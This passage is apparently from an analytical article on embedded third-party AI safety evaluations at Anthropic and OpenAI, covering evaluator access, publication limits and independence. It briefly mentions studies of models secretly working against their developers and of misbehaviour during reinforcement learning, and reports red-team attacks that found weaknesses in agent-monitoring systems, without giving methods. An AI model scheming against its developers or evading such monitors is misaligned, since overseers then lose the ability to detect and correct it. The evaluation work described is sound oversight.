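Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what reviewers published, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

In November, OpenAI announced its own agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its rules cover conflict-of-interest disclosures and "cool off periods", which usually prevent a reviewer from moving straight into a job at the company under review.

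| Evaluator | Developer | Subject | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Can't publish what staff say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
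| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and its monitoring | At first, the misbehaviour study covers only that run |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests | Sees only approved models, documents and researchers |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for what it does. Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, not what it is able to do.

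NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme's access as much more restricted than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list contacts the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would discourage employees who disagree with management.

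OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects these relationships to deepen. Its evaluators can ask to talk to people who aren't on the list. Apollo's terms, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also give it some real protection. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not do so just because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI won't confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but insisted that the terms fell short of Altman's promise, and both judgments are fair.

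Commercial ties complicate the appointment of Goodfire, one of the four. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but a company that a developer has tried to buy, and that works mainly for the developer's own researchers, is closer to a contractor than to an inspector.

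Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, published by Just Security, questioned whether Anthropic's arrangement would create meaningful oversight. One reason for doubt is that the company can choose its evaluators and decide which tier each receives. Anthropic can reply that METR has the right to publish without the company's approval and to question redactions openly. Those rights protect METR's findings once it has access, but they don't help an evaluator that Anthropic never admits.

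Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises a related concern in its title. A reviewer can spend months in a developer's office and still lack the time or skill to find a problem. Commenting on Anthropic's agreement to give six METR employees access to internal AI tools, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and compared them with the large teams of resident examiners at big banks (Global Security Mag, *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the agreement the best news he had seen all week. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

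Small teams have still found things that developers missed. In March, one person from METR found new weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents after attacking it for three weeks. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings, according to The Wall Street Journal. This work needs only a few skilled people, because one successful attack proves that a weakness exists. Declaring a whole company safe would require far more people, as Krell's comparison implies.

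Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has yet given full access to a specialist in a hazardous field such as virology. OpenAI's first four assessments all concern alignment, safeguards or monitoring. Among Anthropic's reviewers, SecureBio knows more about biological risk than METR does, but it is in the lowest tier and can't publish without permission. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after its current review. For now, if SecureBio and Anthropic's biologists disagreed about an ambiguous result, Anthropic could decide whether the public heard about it.
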